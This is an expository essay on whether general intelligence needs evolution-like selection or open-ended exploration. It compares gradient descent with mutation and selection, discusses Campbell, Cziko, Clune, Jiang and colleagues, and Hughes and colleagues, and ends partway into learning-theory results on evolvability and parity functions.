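# Whether general intelligence requires evolution-like selection over many trials in open environments

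## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Human intelligence is a product of biological evolution. Organisms varied, and the traits of those that left more offspring spread over billions of years, in environments that nobody had designed to train them. Engineers, by contrast, train the leading AI models mostly by gradient descent, which changes all of a neural network's adjustable numbers (its parameters) a little at a time, in the direction that most reduces its measured error. People choose the data and tasks that define the error. Some researchers think this method cannot produce general intelligence unless it comes to resemble evolution. Others regard evolution as one way to produce it, and a slow one.

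Ata Zare's *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents an extreme version of the evolutionary view, a theoretical proposal to drop gradient descent altogether and let small programs mutate and compete for energy in an artificial ecology. Zare argues that evolution is the only documented process that has produced general-purpose intelligence without a designed objective, and that designed objectives cause much of what goes wrong in current models. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune made a more cautious case for algorithms that generate their own learners and training environments. Clune called this the only approach certain to work, because it already has on Earth, and thought it more likely than hand-built AI to produce general intelligence first, while granting that hand-built AI might do so instead.

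The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues against the claim by comparing AGI to aircraft. Engineers developed aircraft by studying wings and aerodynamics, not by running an automated search over many generations of body plans. The author expects people to develop AGI in the same way, by writing the learning algorithm themselves.

These writers are not all answering the same question, which is a good part of why the argument goes on.

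### A short history

The idea is about as old as AI research. In the paper that proposed the imitation game, Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He expected the first attempt to be poor, so the experimenter would try one child machine after another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that fixes it. From the 1960s, John Holland and others developed genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, mutate and recombine them, and breed from the best. In the 1990s, artificial life researchers let self-copying programs compete for scarce computing resources in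 systems such as Tierra and Avida, where, according to Zare, parasitism and cooperation evolved spontaneously. But deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks by gradient descent, took over the field. According to Clune, researchers realised around 2012 that they had enough data and computing power to train entire vision systems instead of designing the parts by hand, and the same thing happened in speech and translation.

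### Two ways of taking a step

Fitting a line y = ax + b, which has two parameters, is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose the points are (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 5), and the error is the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. If a and b both start at 0, the line is y = 0, the gaps are 1, 3 and 5, and the error is 1 + 9 + 25 = 35.

Gradient descent uses the rate at which the error changes as each parameter changes, which calculus gives directly from the gaps. For a it is −2 × (0×1 + 1×3 + 2×5) = −26, and for b it is −2 × (1 + 3 + 5) = −18. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the error, and a should move further than b. With a step size of 0.05, the new values are a = 1.3 and b = 0.9, and the error drops from 35 to 2.9. A second step gives a = 1.68, b = 1.14 and an error of 0.30. The exact answer is a = 2, b = 1. The method never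 tried several lines and compared them. In a large network, backpropagation calculates the rates for every parameter in one backward pass.

Mutation with selection needs no calculus. From the same starting point, make four copies, change each at random, and measure the results:

| Change to a | Change to b | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | −0.7 | 25.9 |
| −0.9 | +0.4 | 53.6 |
| +1.0 | +0.6 | 7.9 |
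| −0.3 | −1.1 | 68.7 |

The copy with an error of 7.9 survives and becomes the parent of the next four copies. An evolution strategy refines this slightly by moving the parameters towards the changes that scored best, instead of keeping only the best copy.

The methods perform similarly with two parameters, but blind steps work less well as the number of parameters grows. The textbook chapter *5.4 Random search* considers a bowl-shaped error where the starting point is one unit from the bottom and every random step is one unit long. With one parameter, half of the possible steps go downhill. The chance is at most 43% with two parameters and below 1% with 30. Large language models have billions. These figures depend on step length. Very short random steps go downhill about half the time regardless of the number of parameters, but each one then reduces the error very little.

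One clear advantage of mutation is that it needs only a score. Gradient descent needs an error that varies smoothly with the parameters, and a lost game of chess doesn't provide one.

People who understand the mathematics disagree about whether gradient descent is a kind of selection. One commenter on the LessWrong post *optimisation selective versus predictive* objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and no acceptance or rejection. Another replied that it could be seen as selecting among all the possible local steps. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) gives a third reading, in which a network with more parameters than it needs holds a variety of weight patterns, and training amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest.

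Selection is more usefully defined narrowly, as producing varied candidates, testing them, and keeping or copying the better ones. The wider definitions aren't exactly wrong, but they include too much. If choosing the steepest direction counts as selection, then so does nearly any method of improving anything, and AI depends on selection by definition. Unlike the two gradient steps, the table above shows selection in the narrow sense.

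### How developers train current models

Pretraining means training a model by gradient descent to predict a large fixed collection of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. A language model's predictions can always be compared with the actual next word in the collection, so each one gives an error that gradient descent can use to adjust the model.

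In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers apply it after pretraining, for instance by having a model attempt mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. This resembles selection much more than pretraining does, because the model makes varied attempts and the better ones shape its later behavior, although the training usually works by gradient descent on a single network. Turing pointed out that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments gets no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher needs another channel, such as language. Current practice roughly follows that advice, since models are trained on language first and with rewards afterwards.

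Self-play is training in which a system's opponents or tasks come from copies or earlier versions of itself, so nobody has to supply a stronger teacher.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at human level or above. Writers disagree about what counts as learning in a language model. Zare describes a trained model as a static snapshot, since its parameters stop changing when training stops, and considers this a basic defect. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training to the evolution of the species, and compares a person's learning to a finished model picking up a new skill from the examples in its prompt. Someone who accepts Buckman's comparison will think current models are much closer to general intelligence than someone who accepts Zare's view will.

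### Three claims

The trial claim is that every successful AI method depends on choosing among the results of many trials. The stronger population claim is that general intelligence needs a population of varied candidates with inheritance, as in evolution. The open-environment claim adds that the selection must happen in an environment whose challenges no designer fixed in advance, such as the real world. Existing systems meet some of these conditions without the others.

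AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, fits the trial claim but doesn't support the population claim. It played a huge number of games against versions of itself, and training made the winning moves more likely. This process improved a single line of networks, without a population of rivals that reproduced.

Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes how DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used a population of players that competed against and learned from one another. When AlphaStar beat two professionals five games to none each, it drew on the strategies of five different agents, which, according to the article, were chosen so that no single counter-strategy would defeat them all. But the players competed only inside one commercial video game with fixed rules, so AlphaStar could only produce new ways of playing that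 game. It therefore meets the population claim's condition but not the open-environment claim's.

The reverse combination is rarer. The closest example is the agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), which practised tasks in computer-generated city scenes and improved from its own experience. It then did better than before on most tasks in natural landscapes it had not trained in. It was a single agent with no evolving population, and its environment was only partly open because researchers still decided which kinds of scene to generate and what the agent practised there.

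The word "open-ended" can mislead here because it describes what a process produces, not the environment it runs in. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. By that standard, it counts AlphaGo as open-ended, even though Go is a closed environment, but not models trained on a fixed dataset. The paper also deliberately drops an older requirement that an open-ended system be evolutionary, and it is about superhuman intelligence, which beats every human across a wide range of tasks. It therefore doesn't support the population claim, and it supports the open-environment claim only in part.

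### Necessary, sufficient or cheapest

Each claim also comes in several strengths. If selection is necessary, general intelligence cannot arise without it, and one counterexample would disprove the claim. If selection is sufficient, general intelligence follows wherever selection runs for long enough. If selection is only the most efficient route, the alternatives take more time or computing power. Evolution's success proves that selection in an open world *can* produce general intelligence, but not that nothing else can. Flight also evolved in birds, and people later achieved it by designing aeroplanes.

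A generally intelligent model that had only ever gone through pretraining would count against the claim that many trials are necessary. But developers try many designs and settings and keep the ones that work. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* allows for this sort of search and treats it as ordinary engineering. If trials in the laboratory count, the claim is hard to refute but rather uninformative, since people have always engineered things partly by trial and error.

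The population claim is easier to refute, because a single network that reached general intelligence by gradient descent, with no breeding population anywhere in its training, would be a counterexample. A defender could answer that such a network learned from human writing and so relied on what evolution had already produced. That is a fair reason to doubt that gradient descent could have succeeded from scratch, but it doesn't show that a population is necessary. Evolution also produced the people who build machines, so the same reasoning would rule out any machine they built as a counterexample.

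General intelligence in a system trained only on fixed data and tasks written by its designers would be strong evidence against the open-environment claim. Hughes and colleagues do not rule out that the right fixed dataset could exist, even for superhuman intelligence, but they think it unlikely that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. So although their title uses the word "essential", their argument about how to reach superhuman intelligence is closer to a claim about efficiency.

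It looks doubtful that selection alone is sufficient for general intelligence. In O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros observed that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge or get stuck, and that even the most inventive eventually exhaust their search space. Believers in the open-environment claim blame the closed environments. But an open environment doesn't guarantee general intelligence either, since countless lineages have evolved in the real world without developing anything like a human mind.

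The computation that selection and gradient descent require should be measured, ideally by giving both methods the same problem and the same amount of computing. Clune, whose case rests largely on speed, concedes that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and hopes to find shortcuts. Buckman points out that, under a few assumptions, evolution on average moves traits along the gradient of fitness, and backpropagation calculates the same kind of update far more efficiently. If that is right, gradient descent should need less computation wherever a gradient is available, and selection is most likely to compete on problems that provide only a score.

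## Philosophical arguments for selection and open-ended search

### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that a process of blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". In this process, a creature or thinker produces trials without knowing which will work, some test eliminates the failures, and memory, genes or custom preserve the rest. Campbell's argument extends the trial claim to all learning. Gary Cziko quotes Campbell in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles* (1995), and defends the idea throughout the book in fields from immunology to computing.

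Campbell argued, almost as a point of logic, that anyone who could tell in advance which trial would succeed would already have the knowledge the trial was meant to supply. Going beyond existing knowledge therefore takes some "fumbling in the dark", and the results worth keeping are chosen in hindsight.

In Campbell's scheme, as Principia Cybernetica Web describes it, knowledge that has survived earlier tests stands in for the environment and eliminates bad trials before anyone carries them out, so people don't have to search blindly at every step. For example, a climber rejects most routes by eye because earlier climbers fell off similar ones. These stand-ins also vary and are tested themselves, so they form a hierarchy with blind trials at the bottom.

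Karl Popper held much the same view of science at about the same time. He thought that scientists guess and then try to refute their guesses, and that all knowledge grows this way: "From the amoeba to Einstein, the growth of knowledge is always the same." The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that conjecture and criticism produce explanations, and that good explanations apply far beyond the cases that prompted them. In their argument about open-ended AI, Hughes and colleagues cite the book for their picture of a machine that creates, refutes and refines its own explanations against a source of evidence.

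According to a critical essay from The Nature Institute, Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection is a mindless algorithm with "guaranteed results" and can be described without mentioning organisms. Dennett also arranged minds in a tower of generate-and-test. On the ground floor, evolution generates whole organisms, which are tested by whether they survive. One floor up, an animal tries out actions and repeats the ones that brought a reward. Higher still, a creature tests actions in its imagination, and at the top it also uses thinking tools from its culture, such as words. The algorithm guarantees only that the fitter kind will tend to spread where copies vary and some leave more copies than others, and the fitter kind need not be the cleverer one.

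### What "blind" means

Much of the dispute is about whether the trials in a search are blind. The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that genetic mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, whereas scientists design hypotheses to solve problems they have recognised, and often to correct the errors in their last attempt. Cziko answers in *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* that a scientist can have a purpose without knowing the solution. A scientist looking for a room-temperature superconductor won't add last night's soup to the mixture, because existing knowledge rules it out, but she can't know whether the new mixture will beat the old one until she tests it. Cziko compares this to feeling for a light switch in a dark room, where each discovery narrows the search but some of it stays blind until the hand meets the switch. A hand that has found the wall has two dimensions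 left to search instead of three, and a hand that has found the moulding next to the switch has only one.

In Campbell's theory, "blind" doesn't mean "random". Simonton (2022) admits in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that he treated the two as the same in earlier work, which drew much of the criticism of Campbell's theory. Campbell had given examples of blindness but no exact definition. He later tried to replace the word with "unjustified", but the new term didn't catch on.

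Simonton repairs the idea by quantifying it. Each thought gets three values between 0 and 1: p is the initial probability that the thinker produces it, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how far the thinker knew its usefulness beforehand. A thought is "sighted" to the degree s = p × u × v. It is creative to the degree c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), so it must be original, useful and surprising. In Simonton's example, p is 0.1, u is 0.9 and v is 0.5, which gives c = 0.41 after rounding and s = 0.045. No thought can score high on both measures, because a high s requires high p and v, which make c low.

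Simonton counts it as progress that the theory now follows from the definition of creativity. This is more of a problem when the question is how to build an intelligent machine. If "creative" means "not known beforehand to be useful", then creative thoughts come from trials made without foresight by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition doesn't settle whether a system needs such thoughts to become generally intelligent.

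Even in biology, the evidence for blind variation supports a weaker claim than Campbell's thesis. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* notes that the success of evolutionary theory proves that blind variation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Guided trials would also lead to evolution, as long as something eliminated the bad ones.

### Gradient descent as instruction

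Cziko distinguishes selection from two other ways one thing can come to fit another. Under providence, an outside intelligence supplies the fit, as in the belief that a creator designed each species. Under instruction, the environment shapes the thing directly, as when a locksmith pushes a blank key into a lock and then files it where the lock has left marks. Selection is more like trying keys from a large bunch until one turns.

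Antibodies are one of Cziko's best cases for selection. For about twenty years, immunologists held an instructive theory, in which an invading substance served as a template on which the body moulded a matching antibody. The theory couldn't explain why antibodies produced later usually bind better than earlier ones. Niels Jerne proposed that the body instead generates a large random variety of antibodies and gives those that fit best further rounds of variation and selection. Immunologists still accept the basic idea. Jerne noticed that biologists had several times started with an instructive theory and ended with a selective one, and wondered whether learning in the brain would also turn out to work by selection.

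Cziko defends selection as the source of all new adaptation, but in *Evolutionary Computing*, another chapter of the same book, he concedes that "no trial-and-error and no blind variation and selection" occur in the training of a backpropagation network. He calls this the first clear example of instruction in the book.

The chapter compares mutation to a novice who knows nothing about food, changes a stew recipe at random, tastes the old and new versions, and throws out the worse one. Someone who can cook notices that the stew is too spicy and uses less chilli. Gradient descent is more like the competent cook, except that it corrects every parameter at once. Thagard describes scientists as looking for new hypotheses that correct the error in the last one, which is a more accurate description of gradient descent than of most scientists.

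Simonton's measure applies to thoughts in one person's head, but if we extend it to a small gradient step, the step is almost perfectly sighted and its creativity is close to zero. This is because the method produces only this step, the step reduces the error, and the calculation shows in advance that it will.

The calculation is only reliable near the starting point, though. In the line-fitting example, a first step ten times as long in the same direction would have raised the error from 35 to 1,325. The gradient alone gives the direction but not a safe step size, so engineers often find a good one by trying several.

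Cziko also finds trial and error in other parts of building a network. The designer has to choose the number and arrangement of units, usually by testing different ones. Training can also get stuck in a local minimum of the error, and the engineer may then restart from new random values and keep whichever run works. Both are selection in the narrow sense. But adding a few restarts to a very long series of calculated corrections doesn't turn the corrections into selection. How often large networks get stuck is an empirical question.

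Cziko argues for a more serious limit, that backpropagation can only transfer knowledge and never discover it, because someone must already have the right answers. This made more sense when people had to label each sonar echo as a rock or a mine. Pretraining needs no such labels, and its knowledge comes from a vast number of writers. A network that has learned chemistry from one author and geology from another might answer a question that neither of them could. Even if this still counts as transfer, learning and carrying out a wide range of tasks doesn't obviously require discoveries that are new to the world.

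Cziko classes reinforcement learning as selection, following the computer scientist Andrew Barto. Barto distinguishes a teacher, who knows the right answer and how the network should change, from a critic, who supplies only a score. With a critic, the system has to try things to find out what improves the score. By this standard, developers of current language models use instruction in pretraining and selection afterwards, although the later stage mixes the two because gradient descent usually makes the changes there too. The trial claim is therefore true of some of the training, but not of the part in which the model acquires most of its knowledge of language.

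### Stretching the word

Cziko accepts that Campbell "does go too far" if the thesis is that every mechanism must now work by selection. He falls back on a claim about origins. A mechanism that works by instruction is itself complex and well adapted, so its origin needs explaining, and Cziko thinks the explanation will be selection. For example, scientists tried many kinds of network and training procedure before they arrived at backpropagation, and evolution shaped the scientists.

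The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes the evolution of the mechanisms creatures use to acquire knowledge from the growth of theories by a process like evolution. Campbell's thesis combines the two. Someone can accept that selection produced a learning mechanism but deny that the mechanism itself learns by selection. For example, people developed the lathe through many failed prototypes, but a lathe doesn't shape a table leg by trial and error. Similarly, people don't have to train the next model the way they developed backpropagation.

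The other way to defend the thesis is to call every gradient step a variation and every fall in error a selection. Its supporters may not have noticed that this undercuts another defence of the thesis. Cziko quotes a defender of Campbell who answered the charge of emptiness by naming what the thesis excludes, which is the traditional view that a mind gains knowledge by passively absorbing associations between ideas. A network trained to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text is about as close to passive absorption as anything engineers have built. If that training counts as selection, the thesis no longer excludes the traditional view, and it excludes little beyond the defender's other examples, prayer and meditation.

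Cziko's final defence is that nobody has shown how a process that "completely circumvents" blind variation and selection could generate new knowledge. The word "completely" makes this nearly impossible to answer, since any machine has human designers who tried things. A more modest version seems right. When nobody knows the answer and no measurable error guides the search towards it, somebody or something has to try possibilities and see what happens. This version is about discovery, so the case for open-ended search depends on how much discovery general intelligence involves.

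### Exploration without end

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, approach the matter from the side of training data. They think researchers have become good at learning from data and have neglected the question of which data to learn from. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Generality is relative. Model A is more general than model B on a set of tasks if A reaches a passing level on more of them and does at least as well as B wherever B passes.
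2. A general intelligence is a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense. They call it an "increasingly general intelligence".
3. An agent learns little from challenges it has already mastered or from ones far beyond it, so a fixed environment or dataset eventually has nothing more to teach.
4. An agent that keeps finding new challenges and remembers its old solutions should gain a broad range of abilities, and eventually a broader range than any agent that explores less effectively.
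5. An agent that explores less thoroughly can't be expected to gain more abilities than it would have gained by exploring more.

They conclude that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration facilitates it.

The argument depends heavily on the definition in step 2, which requires endless improvement. Given that requirement, it isn't surprising that the improvement needs an endless source. A machine that could learn and do everything a person can, and then stopped improving, wouldn't count as an increasingly general intelligence, though most people would call it generally intelligent.

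Step 5 is also too weak to support the conclusion. Even if less exploration never leads to *more* ability, it may still lead to a great deal of it. A student who reads half the library will probably know less than one who reads all of it, but may still know a lot. To justify "only if", Jiang and colleagues would have to show that a system without open-ended exploration can't reach general intelligence, not merely that it will be less capable than a system that explores better.

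Jiang and colleagues' definition doesn't imply their further claim that an increasingly general intelligence will in time overtake any agent that isn't one. Suppose the set of tasks includes adding numbers of every length, and a system learns to add slightly longer numbers every day but never learns to translate. It keeps becoming more general than its earlier self, but it never becomes more general than a translator who learned nothing new after school, because it fails at a task the translator passes. If the set of tasks were finite, improvement would have to stop. So the kind of exploration matters as well as whether it is endless, and Jiang and colleagues do say that it should seek challenges at the boundary of the agent's abilities.

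Their practical argument is better. They imagine a virtual assistant that searches the web, buys things and books taxis for its user. Any fixed training dataset would be incomplete, because there is no end to the facts about the world, and it would go out of date as products, events and language changed. Reinforcement learning in a simulator has the same problem, because even a simulator with many adjustable settings can only produce situations its designers allowed for. These are good reasons to keep collecting data, but not to conclude that a system without new data lacks general intelligence. Every person's experience is incomplete too, and someone who returns from a year on a remote island is out of date but no less intelligent.

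To fix the problem, Jiang and colleagues propose two loops. An inner loop trains the model on the data it has, by any method that works, and an outer loop keeps looking for new data worth learning from. The inner loop can use gradient descent, and neither loop requires a breeding population. The paper mentions genetic mutation as one of several forms of exploration, so it doesn't support the claim that general intelligence requires a population.

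The argument gives more support to the open-environment claim, since the outer loop has to search outside any fixed dataset or simulator. But Jiang and colleagues allow either the system or its designer to decide which data to collect next. If designers can do this, a company that retrains its models every few months on material its staff have chosen already runs a slow outer loop. The condition is then easy to meet and no longer separates evolution-like methods from ordinary AI development.

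### Clune's route through generated environments

Clune has a different reason to look beyond data and tasks that people design. Researchers on what Clune calls the manual path first identify the building blocks of intelligence and then combine them. There may be dozens or hundreds of blocks, but the most ambitious combinations Clune knew of in 2019 had about six to thirteen. An AI-generating algorithm would avoid this work by learning the network's structure, its learning algorithm, and the environments in which it trains. Clune considers the environments the hardest and least studied part.

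Clune thinks self-play alone won't supply the necessary challenges, because only the opponent changes and the rest of the agent's world stays fixed. No amount of practice at Go or simulated football will teach an agent to write poetry or do science. This supports part of the open-environment claim, that the challenges have to go beyond one narrow world, but it doesn't show that a varied set chosen by people would fail.

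Clune also doesn't think that scoring candidates for intelligence and keeping the best would work. Borrowing an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, Clune imagines breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. All the bacteria would score zero, so the test couldn't show which ones to breed. Even a score that varies can mislead, because the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal. Engineers rewarded for heating food a little faster each year wouldn't have invented the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

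The argument is stronger against selecting directly for intelligence than against a goal like predicting text, which gives a useful signal from the start. A network that has learned only that "the" is a common word already predicts better than one that has learned nothing. Because people write about nearly everything they do, training a network to predict text also rewards many abilities that nobody listed in advance. This goal could still mislead in the long run if the best predictor of human writing reasoned poorly about anything humans haven't written about, but that is a narrower worry than Clune's.

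The choice between building blocks and AI-generating algorithms also leaves out a third route, in which a developer designs one fairly simple network by hand and trains it on an enormous amount of human writing. Many of the supposed blocks can then develop without anyone building them separately. This route fits rather well with Clune's observation that learned solutions tend to replace hand-made ones, and it needs no generated environments, at least at first.

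Clune doesn't claim that general intelligence requires evolution-like selection. Clune considers the two paths roughly equally promising, and argues for moving resources mainly because nearly everyone was working on the manual one. Clune also says that "evolution is not required" for the system that learns the learning algorithm, since other methods, including gradient-based ones, can do the same job. The proposal to imitate evolution's results with less computation also assumes that some of what evolution did was unnecessary.

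### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues make the most precise case, because they define "open-ended" mathematically. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, scientific papers or versions of a game-playing program. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. ℓ(t, T) is the error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E is the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

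**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

**Learnability:** for every T, and whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that whenever the observer stops learning, some later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random noise is the standard test for definitions of this kind, because every picture is different but nobody finds it interesting. Suppose the screen shows one of four shades at a time, each with a probability of 25%, and the error is the observer's surprise measured in bits. An observer who wrongly expects black 70% of the time, and each of the other shades 10% of the time, has an average error of about 2.62 bits. By watching for longer, the observer can correct this expectation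 and reduce the error to 2 bits, so there is something to learn at first. The television still fails the novelty condition, because an observer who stops learning at any moment will find picture one million no harder to predict, on average, than picture one thousand.

If a remote control keeps switching the television to a new channel with its own arbitrary mixture of shades, each new channel may well be more surprising than all the earlier ones. But watching the earlier channels doesn't reduce the error in predicting the next, so this time learnability fails.

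Hughes and colleagues give a research laboratory as an example that meets their definition of open-endedness. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, yet reading each set of papers helps with the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse might find a series of new aircraft designs novel but couldn't learn from them, while an alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace might understand them all and find nothing new.

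AlphaGo meets Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness for human experts, if the artifacts are the successive versions of the program during training. Its moves surprised professionals, people who studied them improved, and further training produced versions that could beat even those people. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless call it narrow. The rules of Go keep the search manageable, and self-play inside those rules can't produce science or technology that draws on several fields. A system can also be open-ended in their sense without completely mastering its domain. They note that later researchers found simple strategies that amateurs could use to beat programs of the same type.

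They classify models trained on fixed data as the opposite case, general but not open-ended. Such a model has learned the patterns in its training data, so those patterns must be learnable. An observer who also learned them would eventually find nothing new in the model's output, as with the noisy television.

The observer changes between these two verdicts, however:

| What the system produces | Observer | Open-ended? |
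|---|---|---|
| Successive versions of a self-play Go program | Human expert | Yes |
| Successive versions of a self-play Go program | Oracle that knows perfect play | No |
| Output of a model trained on fixed data | Anyone who can model all the training data | No |
| Output of a model trained on fixed data | Human with limited memory, over a broad range of subjects | It may appear so |

Hughes and colleagues make all four judgements in the paper. AlphaGo and a language model contrast much less sharply when the observer is human in both cases, and neither is open-ended when the observer is all-knowing. Hughes and colleagues answer that humans would see the language model's limits if they concentrated on a narrower area such as planning. But they support this with tests of models from 2023 and 2024, which can't establish a limit on every model trained on fixed data.

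The comparison also judges the two systems at different stages. It looks at successive versions of AlphaGo during training, but at the language model's output after training. A finished copy of AlphaGo with frozen parameters wouldn't keep inventing new ways to play either. Successive versions of a language model saved during training do acquire new abilities, and these might surprise a human observer for quite a while.

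Perhaps no real system stays open-ended indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for open-endedness up to some time limit. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of generated task variants, reached its limit after about a month. Hughes and colleagues expect POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, to stop producing novelty once its agents can handle every possible terrain. Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends partly on how long people observe it.

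### From the product to the process

The main argument is that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended because it does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. Humans, as a society, keep making discoveries with no obvious end, so a superhuman intelligence must be able to do the same. This seems right if those tasks include research and invention.

This conclusion is about the finished system, while the open-environment claim is about how the system came to exist. A product can have a property that the process behind it lacks. For example, a programmer can write a few lines of code in an afternoon that keep printing new prime numbers for as long as the computer runs. An open-ended process also need not produce a system that makes discoveries. Evolution on Earth is the usual example of such a process, and it produced barnacles, which make none.

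Hughes and colleagues do connect the two. They argue that open-endedness is "fundamentally an *experiential* process", because a system can keep surprising and teaching an observer only if it takes account of what it has already produced and what the observer now believes. A model would need examples of discovery as it happens to learn this skill from a fixed dataset, and people seldom keep a neat or complete record of how ideas develop. Published papers present the result and leave out most of the failed attempts. Hughes and colleagues also predicted that progress from scaling up models on passive data would soon level off. In their view, the fastest path is to imitate the scientific method, with a model that makes hypotheses, tests them against evidence and learns from the results.

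The missing records are a real difficulty, but laboratory notebooks, program revision histories and long technical discussions online preserve some failures along with the successes. A model might also learn the parts of the skill separately, such as how to propose an explanation, design a test and notice a contradiction, without ever having seen a complete discovery. Nobody can determine by argument alone how much of this is enough.

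A system that needs to adapt to earlier results may be able to do so after training. A scientist may learn from a fixed syllabus and make discoveries later, in the laboratory. Similarly, a model could finish training on fixed data and then work with a record of its past experiments, access to evidence and a way of checking its conclusions. Hughes and colleagues themselves write that a model's ability to respond to its context "breaks the logic" of the argument that models trained on fixed data can't be open-ended, provided that some outside measure of validity is available. If that works, the system making the discoveries is open-ended even though its training was not. Anyone arguing that open-ended training is necessary has to show that a model can't learn the skills for such work from fixed data.

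Their argument also concerns superhuman intelligence, which is a higher threshold than general intelligence. Hughes and colleagues describe artificial general intelligence as human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, and regard models trained on fixed data as significant progress towards it. A defender of the open-environment claim could reply that humans make discoveries, so a machine that can't wouldn't be at human level. That depends on which humans are the standard. An ordinary person can learn an unfamiliar job in a few months and may never discover anything new to the rest of the world. The endless series of discoveries comes from a civilisation of billions of people over many centuries, and a machine could fall far short of that while still being as generally intelligent as any one of them.

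## What evolution and gradient descent can learn in theory

Random mutation with selection can find anything given unlimited time, because it will eventually try every possibility. Learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies what a procedure can find with a reasonable amount of data and computation. Its results bear on whether selection is necessary and how much of each it needs compared with gradient descent.

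### Valiant's model of evolution

In 2007 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model that treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) gives the example of a mechanism that might evolve to set how much of one protein a cell makes based on the levels of related proteins. In the simplest version of the model, n yes-or-no variables describe the organism's circumstances, and the organism responds with +1 or −1.

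The representation is the set of functions, from circumstances to responses, that the organism's genes could encode. Mutation is a random procedure that turns the current function into another one. Performance compares a function r with an ideal function f, which gives the most beneficial response in every circumstance:

Perf(r) = E[f(x) × r(x)]

Here x is a circumstance and E is the average over circumstances, weighted by how often they occur. The product is +1 where the two functions agree and −1 where they disagree. Performance is therefore 1 for a function that is always right, 0.5 for one that is right 75% of the time, and 0 for one that is right half the time. Performance is also called the correlation between r and f.

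Selection compares the current function with a batch of mutants on a sample of circumstances. A mutant is beneficial if it beats the current function by at least a set margin, and neutral if they differ by less than that. One of the beneficial mutants replaces the current function, or a neutral one does if none are beneficial.

A set of functions is evolvable if, whichever function in the set is ideal, this process gets close to it from any starting point. The numbers of generations, mutants and tests must grow no faster than a fixed power of n and of the accuracy required. With n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so this limit separates feasible searches from infeasible ones.

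### Learning from correlations

Most learning algorithms work from individual examples. In the statistical query model, a learner can only query averages, such as how often the answer is yes when the third variable is 1, and each reply is accurate to within some tolerance. A correlational query is a narrower type that returns only the approximate correlation between the target and a function the learner chooses.

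Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a set of functions is evolvable exactly when a learner can find its members using only correlational queries. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) outlines the proof. One direction is easy. A mutant's performance is its correlation with the ideal function, so a learner can use these queries to imitate every round of selection. For the other direction, Feldman showed that a learner needs to know only whether a correlation exceeds some threshold, and he constructed an evolutionary process that determines this.

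Only one function survives each round in Valiant's model, so there is no varied population. Varun Kanade later added recombination, in which two parents produce offspring together. According to Reyzin, this makes evolution equivalent to a learner that makes many correlational queries at the same time. A learner that makes them one after another gets the same answers but takes longer. In this model at least, recombination can therefore save a great many generations, but a varied population isn't necessary, because recombination doesn't make any new set of functions evolvable.

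### The parity problem

Suppose a light has three switches, A, B and C. Some of them are connected to it, and moving any connected switch turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. The light is therefore on when an odd number of connected switches are up. Functions of this kind are called parities. If A and B are the connected switches, a guess of B and C does this badly:

| Switches that are up | Light | Guess | Agree? |
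|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off | Yes |
| C | Off | On | No |
| B | On | On | Yes |
| B, C | On | Off | No |
| A | On | Off | No |
| A, C | On | On | Yes |
| A, B | Off | On | No |
| A, B, C | Off | Off | Yes |

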